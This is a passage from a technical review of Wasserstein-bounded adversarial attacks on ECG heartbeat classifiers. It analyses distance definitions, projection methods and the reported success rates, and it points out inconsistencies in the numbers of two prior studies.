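This matters because wander can reach classifiers and affect their output. Subtracting the mean removes a constant offset, but not the tilt and bend that wander adds to a beat, and the usual 0.05 Hz filter doesn't remove wander at 0.15 Hz or more. In *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021) added real recordings of baseline wander, electrode movement and motion artefacts to 2,678 cleaned ECGs. A network trained on the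 clean signals had F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.70 or 0.79, depending on how the team turned the signals into images. On noisy signals, the scores fell by up to 0.18.

There is also an argument for assigning drifts a large distance. *Computational Diagnostic Techniques for Electrocardiogram Signal Analysis* warns that severe wander can distort the stretch after the main spike and lead to a wrong diagnosis of infarction. If a drift can change the correct diagnosis, the budget should exclude it. But the distance over time also assigns a large value to harmless drifts, including the constant offset.

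### Negative values and unequal totals

The definition of the distance as a transport cost assumes that no value is negative and that both signals have the same total. ECG signals usually break both assumptions.

A standard construction extends the Wasserstein distance to signals with negative values by adding the positive part of each signal to the negative part of the other, flipped upwards. Both composites are non-negative, and they differ by the same amounts as the original signals. W1 depends only on these differences, so its formula doesn't change. Lager, Mordant and Moscovich (2025), in *Quantifying the noise sensitivity of the Wasserstein metric for images*, note that the result is a metric for p = 1 but not for larger p. Piccoli, Rossi and Tournus (2019), in *A Wasserstein norm for signed measures*, give an example with p = 2 in which moving one unit from position 0 to position 4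 gives a distance of 4 directly, but the distances through an intermediate signal with a negative value add up to only 2√2 ≈ 2.83.

The interpretation changes because mass can now travel between the positive and negative parts of the same signal, which Sambridge and colleagues object to. For example, if the signal at two neighbouring steps is (2, 0), the perturbation (−2, +2) moves the peak to the next step. If the signal is (2, −2), the same perturbation erases a peak and the dip beside it. The Wasserstein distance is 2 in both cases, although only the first change is a shift.

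*Signed Wasserstein distance for room impulse response comparison* (Fabiani, Schlecht and Elvander, 2026) tests this signed distance on simulated room echoes. Over ten trials, estimating the room's dimensions by minimising the signed Wasserstein distance gave a mean error of 0.42, compared with 2.58 for a squared-error measure. The Wasserstein distance did worst when used to estimate how much sound the walls absorb (0.0115 against 0.0004). Absorption mainly affects the height of the echoes, while moving a wall shifts them in time, so the results suggest that the distance is more useful for changes in timing than for changes in height.

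Unequal totals are a more serious obstacle, because no plan can turn 9 units of earth into 10. Wessell concedes in a footnote that the distance is technically undefined for two vectors whose sums differ, and defends its use by citing its empirical success elsewhere in machine learning. The formula still returns a number, but it depends on where the extra mass is. The spike of 0.1 gives a distance of 4.9 at step 48, 9.6 at step 1 and 0.1 at step 96. In effect, the formula moves the missing mass in from one step beyond the end of the signal.

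This lets an attacker change values more late in the heartbeat than early in it. If nothing else changes, a budget of 0.1 allows the last value to rise by 0.1 but the first by only 0.001. This advantage is arbitrary, because summing from right to left would reverse it and the direction of the sum has no medical meaning. The same effect appears in the lift after the main spike, where carrying the surplus to the end of the signal contributes 74 of the total distance of 95.

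### Remedies

Sambridge and colleagues review ways of preparing time series for transport and find no universally accepted one. The simplest is to add a constant α to every value until none is negative, then divide each signal by its total. Thorpe and colleagues object that a large α makes the distance insensitive to shifts, because the distance for a given shift shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/α. On the test signal, moving the peak gives a distance of 0.020 with α = 1 and 0.002 with α = 10, so a budget of 0.01 would exclude this shift in the first case and allow it in the second.

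Rescaling can also change the ranking of the perturbations. With α = 1, the distance is 0.044 for the offset, 0.049 for the alternating pattern, 0.020 for the moved peak and 0.024 for the spike. Before rescaling, the offset's distance was 97 times that of the alternating pattern. It is now slightly smaller, because dividing by the total cancels most of a constant lift. Fabiani and colleagues accept a similar loss when they normalise signals with different totals, which discards absolute loudness, because they care about shape.

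Another approach treats the positive and negative parts of the signal separately. For each part, the transform in *The Signed Cumulative Distribution Transform for 1-D Signal Analysis and Classification* (Aldroubi, Díaz Martín and colleagues, 2021) stores the total and a function that matches the part's cumulative curve to that of a fixed reference signal. The transform keeps all the information in the signal and needs neither positive values nor equal totals. However, small changes near zero, where much of an ECG trace lies, can alter the stored functions greatly. If a signal has no negative part, the transform stores zeros for it. A dip to −0.001 creates a negative part with a tiny total but a complete matching function, which depends on where the dip is and not on its depth. An attack budget that compared these functions directly would treat this negligible dip as a large change. Sambridge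 and colleagues add that separate transport artificially disconnects the positive and negative parts of a waveform.

Unbalanced transport allows mass to appear or disappear with a penalty. *Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (Chizat, Peyré and colleagues, 2015) develops a family of such distances for non-negative signals, and Piccoli and colleagues extend a related one to signals with negative values. In the Piccoli version, removing or adding one unit adds a to the distance, and moving it by one step adds b. With a = 10 and b = 1, the distance is 1 for the spike wherever it is, still 2 for the moved peak, 4.8 for the alternating pattern and 96 for the offset. This removes the arbitrary advantage at the end of the signal. However, someone has to choose a, which also limits how far mass can usefully travel, because beyond 20 steps, deleting a peak and creating a new one gives a smaller distance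 than moving it.

Thorpe and colleagues avoid treating height as mass. Their transportation Lp distance gives every time step equal weight and matches points on the two curves. Matching time s on one curve f with time t on the other curve g costs

|s − t|^p / λ + |f(s) − g(t)|^p,

where λ sets the price of moving in time. When λ is very small, only vertical changes are affordable and the result is an ordinary Lp distance. When λ is very large, moving in time is almost free and the result approaches the Wasserstein distance over amplitudes. With p = 1, moving the peak by one step costs the smaller of 4 and 2/λ, divided by the 96 steps. The distance accepts negative values and unequal totals, and a rapid oscillation costs more as its amplitude grows. But it gives up the large gap between drift and alternation, since with p = 1 neither can cost more than its mean absolute change of 0.1.

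*An Efficient Transport-Based Dissimilarity Measure for Time Series Classification under Warping Distortions* (Aldroubi, Díaz Martín and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that transports the signal's absolute slope instead of its height. The absolute slope is never negative, and dividing it by its total makes any two signals comparable. The optimal transport plan maps the time axis of one signal to that of the other, and the measure compares the signals' values at the matched times. It takes on the order of n log n operations, compared with n² for dynamic time warping (DTW).

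This measure is zero whenever two signals differ only by stretching or compressing time. That helps when classifying signals recorded at varying speeds, but it makes the measure risky as an attack budget for ECGs, where the diagnosis can depend on the interval between two waves. Rapid noise is also a problem, because the alternating pattern raises the test signal's total absolute slope from 4 to 22.2 and so would largely determine how the two time axes match.

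### Do the reported numbers fit the printed formulas?

Wessell and Wang and colleagues both give the formula for the Wasserstein distance over time. Wang and colleagues also describe it as moving "feature mass" from one time step to another, but several of the numbers they report do not fit this distance.

Wessell illustrates the distance with two similar curves. Their L1 distance is 24.0, their L2 distance 2.45 and their Wasserstein distance 0.25. By the inequality L1 ≤ 2W, a Wasserstein distance over time must be at least 12, which is 48 times the reported value. The two norms also imply that the curves differ by the same absolute amount, 0.25, at every step. For a signal of 96 steps, 24.0 is the largest L1 distance that an L2 distance of 2.45 allows, and it occurs only when all the absolute differences are equal.

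If the change is a uniform offset of 0.25, the Wasserstein distance over amplitudes is exactly 0.25, while the distance over time is 1,164. The example would then show little about the merits of the Wasserstein distance. Wessell stresses that L1 is about 100 times larger than the distance over amplitudes, but L1 sums the 96 changes and the other averages them. The mean absolute change is also 0.25 (24/96).

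Wessell's averages for attacks on ECG200 classifiers support the same conclusion. For the attack that minimises Wasserstein distance against one network, the average Wasserstein distance is 0.006 and the average L1 distance is 0.197. This breaks L1 ≤ 2W if both columns use the same scale, as do 23 of the 32 rows in the table. But all 32 rows satisfy the limit for amplitudes, which is that the Wasserstein distance is at most the mean absolute change.

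The L1 column appears to contain means rather than sums. DTW in its usual form, a sum of absolute differences, cannot exceed the summed L1 distance, but the row with an L1 value of 0.197 has an average DTW distance of 12.4. If 0.197 is a mean over 96 steps, the summed L1 distance is 18.9, which is consistent with that DTW distance.

A different scale for the Wasserstein column could also explain the table. Dividing the distance over time by 96 would fit only the two curves, and dividing it by 96² would fit only the attack averages. A single constant between about 1,500 and 4,700 would fit both, but no such constant appears in the thesis. The distance over amplitudes is a simpler explanation because it needs no constant, but rescaling each signal by its own total could produce many other values.

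Wang and colleagues report that among their adversarial examples with a Wasserstein distance of 0.01, the largest L∞ size is 0.2. But L∞ can't exceed the Wasserstein distance over time, so under the printed formula it should be at most 0.01, a twentieth of the reported value. The formula contains a misprint, since its inner sums repeat u_i where they should add up u_1 to u_i. This doesn't explain the gap, because even the formula as printed gives a distance at least as large as L∞.

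Dividing the distance by the number of steps would be enough to allow a change of 0.2. On a 96-step signal, a distance of 0.01 would then correspond to 0.96 before the division. The distance over amplitudes also allows this change, since a single change of 0.2 adds only about 0.002 to the average. Rescaling the signals is another possibility, because the theorem that Wang and colleagues borrow for their defence assumes inputs that add up to 1, but their description of the attack doesn't include rescaling.

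The arithmetic shows that neither set of numbers comes from applying the printed formula to the unscaled signals, but not which calculation produced them. Only the code could show whether the programs treated each signal as a list of masses or as a set of values, whether they shifted or rescaled it, and where they averaged instead of summing.

The answer affects what the attacks demonstrate. Wang and colleagues describe an adversarial ECG at a Wasserstein distance of about 0.06 as fairly indistinguishable from the original. Under the printed formula this would be unsurprising, because no value could have changed by more than 0.06. If the distance were computed over amplitudes instead, it would allow large rearrangements in time, and the result would depend much more on how the attack chose its perturbation. The amplitude version would also not match Wasserstein smoothing, whose guarantee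 covers mass that flows between neighbouring positions.

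## How is a Wasserstein-bounded attack constructed?

Projected gradient descent (PGD) can search within any distance, provided it can bring a candidate signal back within the budget. This projection only clips each value under L∞, but under the Wasserstein distance the attack must solve an optimisation problem in every round. Researchers first encountered this problem with images. Wang and colleagues then adapted the image-based approach to ECGs as Wasserstein projected gradient descent (WPGD), while Wessell avoided projection by adding the distance to the attack's objective as a penalty.

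### Wasserstein attacks on images

Projection means finding the allowed signal nearest to the candidate, usually in Euclidean distance. The L∞ projection is easy because each value has its own limit. Wasserstein projection is harder because mass that leaves one position must arrive at another, and all movement counts toward a single budget. In two dimensions, even computing the Wasserstein distance requires finding an optimal transport plan.

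Wong, Schmidt and Kolter proposed the first attack of this kind in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019). They scaled each image's pixel values to sum to 1, so a radius of 0.1 allows 10% of the image's mass to move by one pixel. An exact projection has to find the new image and its transport plan together, and that plan has about a million entries for one colour channel of a 32 × 32 image.

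Wong and colleagues made the problem manageable by letting mass move only within a 5 × 5 neighbourhood and by adding an entropy term. This term favours plans that spread mass over many routes and allows a fast solution by Sinkhorn iteration. The resulting image always stays within the budget, but it isn't the nearest allowed one. At a radius of 0.1, the attack cut a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, from 94.7% to 3%.

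The approximate projection moves points too far towards the centre of the ball. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, generated two random lists of 400 numbers at a distance of 0.797 and projected one onto a ball around the other. With a radius of 0.5, the result should lie exactly at 0.5, but the approximate method put it between 0.267 and 0.437, depending on the strength of the entropy term. With a radius of 1.0, the list was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but it ended between 0.356 and 0.555. An attack that takes small steps makes little progress because every projection pulls the candidate back towards the original.

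Wu and colleagues instead searched over transport plans and computed the altered image from the plan. Their exact projection adds a penalty on transport, finds the best plan for that penalty, and adjusts the penalty by bisection until the plan is within the transport limit, typically in 15 rounds. They also used the Frank–Wolfe method, which needs no projection. It finds the allowed plan that maximizes a linear approximation of the loss, then moves part of the way towards it. Any weighted average of two allowed plans is also allowed, so the attack stays within the limit. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 0.005, PGD reduced accuracy to 3.4% with the exact projection but only to 65.6% with the approximate one, so the network had seemed fairly robust only because the earlier search was weak.

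*Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (Hu, Salman and colleagues, 2020) showed that if the distance compares images only after scaling each to the same total, an attacker can dim an image while the distance stays at zero. Dividing the brightness of handwritten digits by 30 made a network trained to resist Wasserstein attacks misclassify 86% of them. Hu and colleagues therefore required the total brightness to stay the same. Dividing each time series by its total, a common remedy for unequal totals, has the same flaw.

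The second problem they corrected was clipping. Earlier attacks clipped pixel values to the valid range of 0 to 1 after the projection, which changes their sum and can increase the Wasserstein distance. With stronger attacks, the clipped images exceeded the distance budget by 50% on average. Hu and colleagues instead projected onto the set of images that satisfy both the Wasserstein and L∞ limits. Their L∞ limit keeps pixel values in the valid range, whereas the one in WPGD limits the change from the original signal.

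The size and form of the gradient step also affect the attack's strength. Hu and colleagues attacked the same kind of specially trained digit classifier at one fixed budget. The original attack left its accuracy at 94%, and larger steps reduced it to 88%. Accuracy fell to 39% when they also made each step proportional to the gradient instead of using only its signs.

### The three operations of WPGD

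A univariate signal removes one obstacle, because its Wasserstein distance has a closed form and needs no transport plan. Each round of WPGD has three operations:

1. The attack adds a multiple of the loss gradient to the current signal.
2. It clips every value to within ε of the original signal, as L∞ PGD does.
3. It lowers the Wasserstein distance from the original by gradient descent until the distance is below the budget C. If this takes too many iterations, the routine stops and returns "False".

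*Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) also uses the name WPGD, but for a different algorithm, and *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) uses a similar attack, W-PGD-Budget. Both attacks share one Wasserstein budget among many examples, so the attacker can change some greatly and others hardly at all. Wang and colleagues give every signal its own budget.

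They acknowledge that the third operation may not find the exact projection. Its descent heads towards the original signal and stops on entering the ball, rather than searching for the allowed signal nearest to the candidate. Their printed definition of the projection has the same problem, because it minimises the distance from the original signal and doesn't involve the candidate. Taken literally, it would always return the original signal, which is at distance zero.

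Wang and colleagues clip first to start the descent closer, because descent from a distant candidate can be slow and can end at a poor solution. They compare two successful adversarial examples, both at a Wasserstein distance of 0.99, and judge the clipped one harder to see. They also report that clipping generally raises the success rate if the L∞ budget suits the signal.

Under the printed distance formula, however, clipping does not ensure that the final perturbation meets the L∞ limit. No value can change by more than the Wasserstein distance over time, so if C is no larger than ε, the Wasserstein budget already enforces the limit, and clipping affects only where the descent starts. If C is larger, the descent can undo the clipping. Suppose ε = 0.2, C = 1 and the clipped perturbation is (0.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2), whose distance is 1.2. One descent step of size 0.01 gives (0.16, 0.17, −0.22,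 0.19). The distance is now 0.90, which is within the budget, but the third value has changed by 0.22, which exceeds the L∞ limit of 0.2.

The running times also suggest that the experiments used a different distance from the printed one. WPGD took longer than L∞ PGD, but the difference almost disappeared when the two budgets were equal. The distance over amplitudes would explain this because it never exceeds L∞, so a clipped signal would already be within the Wasserstein budget and need no descent. Under the distance over time, however, a perturbation that uses its full L∞ allowance at all 96 steps of an ECG200 heartbeat would be at least 48 times the budget. A rescaled version of the distance over time could also explain the result.

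### The gradient of the distance over time

The printed formula still determines what the descent would do if an attacker implemented it as written. In terms of the perturbation's running totals S_i, the distance is W = |S_1| + ... + |S_n|. Raising δ_k by a small amount raises every running total from S_k onwards by the same amount and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. Each affected term |S_i| then grows if S_i is positive and shrinks if it is negative. Hence

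∂W/∂δ_k = sgn(S_k) + sgn(S_(k+1)) + ... + sgn(S_n).

The k-th entry of the gradient adds up n − k + 1 signs, so it can be as large as n for the first entry and at most 1 for the last. When all the running totals have the same sign, the descent changes the early values most. For the offset, which raises all 96 values by 0.1, a descent step of size 0.01 lowers the first value of the perturbation by 0.96, from 0.1 to −0.86, and the last by 0.01. When the signs alternate, they largely cancel, and the early values no longer change much more than the later ones.

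The preference for early steps is another arbitrary effect of summing from left to right. *Relaxed Earth Mover's Distances for Chain- and Tree-connected Spaces* (Martinez, Haurilet and colleagues, 2016) derives the same sum of signs for training neural networks, but adds a correction that keeps the total mass constant, which amounts to subtracting the gradient's mean from every entry. If all the running totals are positive, this turns a gradient that falls from 96 to 1 into one that falls from 47.5 to −47.5, which treats the two ends of the signal symmetrically. WPGD's printed update omits this correction.

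Martinez and colleagues also report that gradient descent on this distance has difficulty converging. The gradient depends only on signs, so it doesn't shrink as the distance does, and a fixed step can keep overshooting the minimum.

The difficulty affects even the perturbations that the distance is meant to favour. Moving one unit of mass to the next step, as in δ = (0, −1, 1, 0), gives the running totals (0, −1, 0, 0) and a distance of 1. If the sign of zero is taken as 0, the gradient is (−1, −1, 0, 0). A descent step of size 0.01 then raises the distance to 1.03, because it moves three running totals away from zero. The descent makes progress only on average, so a low iteration limit may stop it before it reaches the budget. Martinez and colleagues address this by squaring the running totals, which makes the gradient shrink smoothly. An attacker could descend on the squared version and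 still use the ordinary distance to decide when to stop.

### Exact projection in running totals

For the distance over time, an attacker doesn't need to settle for an approximation. Let d be the perturbation after the gradient step. The exact projection is the perturbation δ that minimises Σ(δ_i − d_i)² subject to W(δ) ≤ C. Since δ_i = S_i − S_(i−1), with S_0 = 0, the same problem in running totals is

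minimise Σ (S_i − S_(i−1) − d_i)² subject to |S_1| + ... + |S_n| ≤ C.

The objective is a sum of squared linear expressions, and the constraint is an L1 budget. Both are convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. A heartbeat of 96 steps gives 96 unknowns, far fewer than a transport plan has. The attacker can keep the signal's total unchanged by fixing S_n at zero.

The running totals are the one-dimensional version of the flows between neighbouring pixels that Levine and Feizi (2019) use for their defence in *Wasserstein Smoothing*. Such flows can be kept within an L1 budget by projecting them onto an L1 ball. *Efficient Projections onto the ℓ1-Ball for Learning in High Dimensions* (Duchi, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, 2008) gives an exact method for this projection. The method finds a threshold θ by sorting the entries by absolute size, then reduces each entry's absolute size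 by θ, setting entries smaller than θ to zero.

Applying this method once to the running totals of d finds the nearest allowed running totals, but not necessarily the nearest allowed signal, because each value of the signal depends on two neighbouring totals. To find the nearest signal, an attacker can alternate small gradient steps on the objective above with Duchi and colleagues' projection. Alternatively, the attacker can run the whole attack on the running totals, as Wu and colleagues did with transport plans. The L1 projection is then exact for the running totals, and sorting 96 numbers takes almost no time.

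### A projection worked by hand

In a four-step example, the signal is x = (0, 2, 1, 0) and the gradient step raises every value by 0.3. The running totals of d = (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, which sum to a distance of 3.0. The budget is C = 0.4.

At the exact solution, the correction d − δ equals a multiple λ of the gradient of W, evaluated at the solution rather than at the starting point. If a running total is exactly zero, any number between −1 and 1 can take the place of its sign in the gradient.

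Suppose first that all four running totals remain positive. The gradient is then (4, 3, 2, 1), and subtracting λ times this vector lowers the distance by 30λ. Reducing the distance to 0.4 requires λ = 2.6/30 ≈ 0.087, which would change the first value to about −0.05. That would make the first running total negative, so the assumption fails.

Fixing the first running total at zero makes the first value of δ zero too. The other three values become 0.3 − 3λ, 0.3 − 2λ and 0.3 − λ, and the running totals add up to 1.8 − 14λ. This sum equals 0.4 when λ = 0.1, which gives δ = (0, 0, 0.1, 0.2) and running totals of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The correction is (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), or 0.1 times (3, 3, 2, 1). This last vector is a valid gradient if the four running totals contribute 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the solution is exact. The projected signal is (0, 2, 1.1, 0.2).

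With a step size of 0.01, WPGD's descent starts by subtracting (0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01) from δ in each iteration. After eight iterations, the first running total is negative, which changes the gradient. The descent enters the ball after eleven iterations, at δ = (−0.04, 0.01, 0.08, 0.19). The table compares this result with the exact projection and two simpler methods.

| Method | Projected perturbation | Wasserstein distance over time | Euclidean distance from d |
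|---|---|---|---|
| Exact projection | (0, 0, 0.10, 0.20) | 0.40 | 0.480 |
| L1 projection of the running totals | (0, 0, 0.05, 0.30) | 0.40 | 0.492 |
| WPGD's descent | (−0.04, 0.01, 0.08, 0.19) | 0.36 | 0.510 |
| Shrinking all values equally | (0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04) | 0.40 | 0.520 |

The descent leaves a tenth of the budget unused and ends about 6% further from the candidate than necessary. This error is much smaller than the one Wu and colleagues found for images, although a longer signal or a larger step could increase it.

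Oddly, the exact projection turns a uniform lift into one that affects only the end of the signal, where extra mass adds least to the distance. If the attacker had to keep the total mass unchanged, the projection would remove the lift entirely.

### What the strongest small perturbation looks like

Running totals also help identify which perturbations raise the classifier's loss most within a Wasserstein budget. Let h_i be the rate at which the loss rises with the value at step i. Raising S_i slightly raises the value at step i and lowers the next one equally, so the loss changes at the rate h_i − h_(i+1). For the last running total, the rate is h_n. To a first approximation, an attack with a small budget raises the loss most by using all of it on the one running total with the largest rate.

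If h = (1, 3, −2, 0), for example, the four rates are −2, 5, −2 and 0. The attacker's best move is to raise the second value by C and lower the third by C, which increases the loss by about 5C. The strongest small Wasserstein perturbation therefore changes only two neighbouring steps, which would put a sharp kink in an ECG trace. An L∞ attack would instead change every value whose gradient isn't zero.

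Wu and colleagues observed something similar in images. Wong and colleagues had noted that their perturbations followed the shapes of the pictured objects, and attributed this to the Wasserstein distance. Using accurate methods, Wu and colleagues obtained sparse perturbations that moved only a few pixels. The shapes reappeared when they strengthened the entropy term. The earlier examples therefore looked natural partly because of the approximation, and the descent may likewise explain part of how a WPGD perturbation looks.

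This is a better reason for an L∞ limit than search speed. A limit on each value prevents the attack from using its whole budget on one kink, but only if the limit still holds after the Wasserstein projection. Adding the condition |S_i − S_(i−1)| ≤ ε to the exact problem would enforce the limit and keep the problem convex.

### Penalising the distance instead

Wessell builds on an attack that has no projection step. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, developed it for image classifiers. It minimises

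D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ),

where D is the chosen distance, f measures how far the classifier is from giving the attacker's target label, and c sets the balance between the two. Wessell uses

f(x + δ) = max( max_(i≠t) Z_i − Z_t, −κ ).

Here Z_i is the classifier's raw score for label i, before it converts the scores into probabilities, and t is the target label. If "normal" scores 2.0 and the target "infarction" scores 0.5, f is 1.5. f falls to zero when the scores are equal and stops falling once the target leads by κ. After that, the optimiser can only improve the objective by reducing the distance.

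This approach needs only the gradient of D, so changing the distance means changing one term. Wessell tries the L2 norm, the Wasserstein distance, and the mixture

D = (1 − α) · L2 + α · Wasserstein,

with seven values of α from 0 to 1. The L∞ version needs an adjustment. The norm's gradient affects only the largest change, which can make the optimiser oscillate, so the attack penalises every change above a threshold and gradually lowers the threshold. The aim of the mixture is to combine the strengths of L2 and Wasserstein distance.

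The influence of each distance depends on its scale as well as on α. For the alternating pattern of ±0.1 over 96 steps, L2 is 0.98 and the Wasserstein distance over time is 4.8, so the two terms are equal at α ≈ 0.17. The Wasserstein distance over amplitudes is at most 0.1, so with that distance the terms would be equal at α ≈ 0.91 or higher.

Scale may also explain why the Wasserstein attack reached its highest success rates at a much lower c than the L2 and L∞ attacks, a result that puzzled Wessell. For a perturbation spread evenly over 96 steps, the distance over time is at least 4.9 times L2, so it should require a higher c. The distance over amplitudes is at most about a tenth of L2, so it would barely penalize the perturbation and a low c would be enough. This fits the other signs that Wessell's program didn't compute the printed formula.

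The printed settings also seem inconsistent with the ECG200 results. Each attack starts from random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and runs for 50 iterations of Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each value, at a learning rate of 0.01. Adam typically moves a value by no more than about the learning rate per iteration, or 0.5 over the whole run. The initial noise has a mean absolute size of 0.80. Even if every value moved 0.5 towards zero, with smaller values stopping at zero, the mean would still be about 0.40. Yet the largest average L1 value reported for ECG200 is 0.256, and these values appear to be means per time step. If so, either the noise was smaller than stated or the optimiser moved the values further than this estimate allows.

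The random start also makes single examples unreliable. In Wessell's plots for one heartbeat, the perturbation is smaller at α = 0.5 than at 0.25 or 0.75. Wessell suggests a lucky starting point could explain such differences.

### Choosing between a budget and a penalty

A fixed budget suits testing whether an attack exists within a given radius. A successful WPGD attack shows that one does, but as with any PGD attack, a failure doesn't show that none exists. The inexact projection makes a failure even less conclusive.

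The penalty form is suited to estimating the smallest change that fools the classifier. Any successful attack gives an upper bound on this change. To tighten the bound, Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest weight c that works on each input. Wessell instead applies one value of c to 100 test signals at a time, and varies it from 0.0005 to 20 between experiments. Wessell's reported distances are therefore averages at a given weight, and smaller perturbations may have succeeded on many of the signals.

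Duchi and colleagues note that the budget and penalty forms are equivalent for a convex objective, because every budget corresponds to some penalty weight. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the two forms may produce different perturbations.

Attackers can also combine the methods or use one to solve the problem the other was designed for. Wong and colleagues estimated the smallest radius needed to attack images of handwritten digits by starting at 0.3 and enlarging the ball by 10% every ten iterations until the attack succeeded. *Fre-CW* (2025) adapts the Carlini–Wagner attack to time series forecasting and adds a projection that keeps the altered series close to the original.

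The penalty form made it easier for Wessell to compare distances. Equal budgets in two distances would not make a fair comparison, but Wessell could adjust c for each distance until most of the attacks succeeded about 90 to 95% of the time, and then ask people which altered heartbeats looked natural.

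## How often do these attacks fool ECG classifiers?

At its best settings, WPGD changed the predicted label of every heartbeat in one ECG dataset, 74% in another and 62% in a third. Wessell's penalty attacks reached 100% against most networks, but without a fixed budget. These rates come from small datasets of single heartbeats and networks with no defences. They also depend heavily on how well each attack searched, so we may learn little about the distances by comparing the rates.

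### The datasets and networks

Wessell worked in the same research group at Emory University as Wang and colleagues. Their studies used the same three datasets from the UCR archive and the same four kinds of network, and they report identical accuracies for unaltered heartbeats. Any flaw in the data or the networks would therefore affect both studies.

The network designs come from *Deep learning for time series classification* (2018), a review that compared nine architectures. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) has separate weights for each time step. The other three networks slide short filters along the signal, so they can detect a shape wherever it occurs. The convolutional network (CNN) has two layers of these filters, the fully convolutional network (FCN) has three and the residual network (ResNet) has nine.

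*UCR Time Series Classification Archive* (Dau, Keogh and colleagues, 2018) provides a simple baseline that gives each test heartbeat the label of the nearest training heartbeat by Euclidean distance.

| Dataset | Steps | Training / test heartbeats | What the label means | MLP | FCN | CNN | ResNet | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG200 | 96 | 100 / 100 | Normal or infarction | 91.6% | 90.0% | 83.0% | 89.0% | 88.0% |
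| ECG5000 | 140 | 500 / 4,500 | One of five beat types | 93.1% | 93.9% | 92.8% | 93.4% | 92.5% |
| ECGFiveDays | 136 | 23 / 861 | Day of recording | 97.9% | 98.7% | 88.5% | 99.3% | 79.7% |

The baseline beats the CNN on ECG200 and comes within 1.4 percentage points of every network on ECG5000, so these two tasks hardly need deep learning. The MLP's 91.6% accuracy on ECG200 is presumably an average over several trained networks, because a single network tested on 100 heartbeats can only score a whole-number percentage. *Deep learning for time series classification* averages its accuracies over ten training runs. The 91.6% may therefore not be the accuracy of the network under attack.

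Wang et al. and Wessell both give the length of an ECG5000 heartbeat as 160 steps, but it is 140. They also describe the dataset's five labels as degrees of heart failure, which doesn't fit the origin of the data. All 5,000 heartbeats come from one patient's recording, about 20 hours long, in PhysioNet's *BIDMC Congestive Heart Failure Database*, which covers 15 people who all had severe heart failure.

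According to ScaDS's course notebook *Long Short-Term Memory models for ECG data*, the ECG5000 labels describe the shape of the beat, with one normal class and four abnormal ones. A program assigned these labels, and PhysioNet notes that nobody corrected the database's annotations by hand. A successful attack on ECG5000 therefore makes the classifier mistake one type of beat for another, rather than misjudge the severity of heart failure.

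ECGFiveDays is even further from a medical task. All its heartbeats come from one 67-year-old man, and the classifier has to tell whether a beat comes from the first or the last day of a five-day period. With only 23 training examples, a network could rely on anything that differed between the two sessions, such as the position of the electrodes. Wessell left this dataset out of the reader study partly because telling the two days apart has little bearing on ECG security.

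The archive stores each heartbeat in all three datasets rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An L∞ budget of 0.1 therefore allows each value to change by up to a tenth of the heartbeat's standard deviation. As described, neither attack rescales the altered heartbeat again before classification. A real system that rescales every incoming signal would cancel some of these perturbations.

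### WPGD's success rates

Wang and colleagues varied WPGD's L∞ and Wasserstein budgets one at a time. The highest success rates they found across their settings were 100% for ECG5000, 74% for ECGFiveDays and 62% for ECG200.

The ECG200 figure is imprecise because the test set has only 100 heartbeats. If the attack covered all of them, sampling error alone gives a margin of about ten percentage points either way, compared with about three for ECGFiveDays. Choosing the best of many settings also tends to raise the reported rates slightly.

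As either budget grew, success rates rose at first, but on ECG200 and ECGFiveDays they later fell. This could not happen with a perfect search, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. For example, if an attack fools 62 of 100 heartbeats at one budget and only 50 at a larger one, the second search missed at least 12 heartbeats that it could have fooled.

Wang and colleagues also attribute the fall to the search, arguing that the space becomes too large for the projection to find a good solution. The iteration limit in WPGD's projection could be one cause. With a looser L∞ budget, the clipped signal can start further outside the Wasserstein ball, so the descent needs more iterations and is more likely to reach the limit before finishing.

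The iteration limit can't explain why success also fell under a looser Wasserstein budget, since a larger ball is easier to reach. The attack may have found a signal that fooled the classifier, then moved past it and kept only its last candidate.

The fall in success rate is also hard to reconcile with the running times. With equal budgets, WPGD took barely longer than L∞ PGD, so its projection apparently changed almost nothing. Raising the Wasserstein budget should therefore have left the success rate unchanged, but Wang and colleagues report that the rate fell especially when the Wasserstein budget was the larger of the two.

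A tester can correct for this by counting a heartbeat as fooled if any run succeeded at the same or tighter budgets. The success rate then can't fall as the budgets grow, and it may exceed the old peak because different runs can fool different heartbeats. WPGD's published peaks are therefore lower bounds on the share of heartbeats that can be fooled. For the network that gave 62% on ECG200, at least 62% of the tested heartbeats have an adversarial example at those budgets or any looser ones.

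### Why was ECG5000 the easiest target?

Wang and colleagues suggest that having five classes makes ECG5000 easier to attack. WPGD is untargeted, so it can succeed with any of four wrong labels on ECG5000 but with only one on the other datasets. How much this helps the attacker depends on how close the nearest wrong class is to the heartbeat being attacked.

Wessell's attacks offer a partial check because they must produce one chosen label, so they lack the advantage of a free choice. They still reached 100% on ECG5000 against every network except the MLP, and the MLP on ECG5000 was the hardest target in all of Wessell's experiments. This fits the idea that a free choice of label helps, but the two attacks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm it.

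The other explanation is that the classes of ECG5000 overlap. Wang and colleagues base this on t-SNE plots, which place similar data points close together on a plane. The classes look well separated for ECG200 but not for ECG5000. However, gaps between groups in a t-SNE plot do not reliably reflect the original distances, and the plots show the data rather than the network's decision boundaries.

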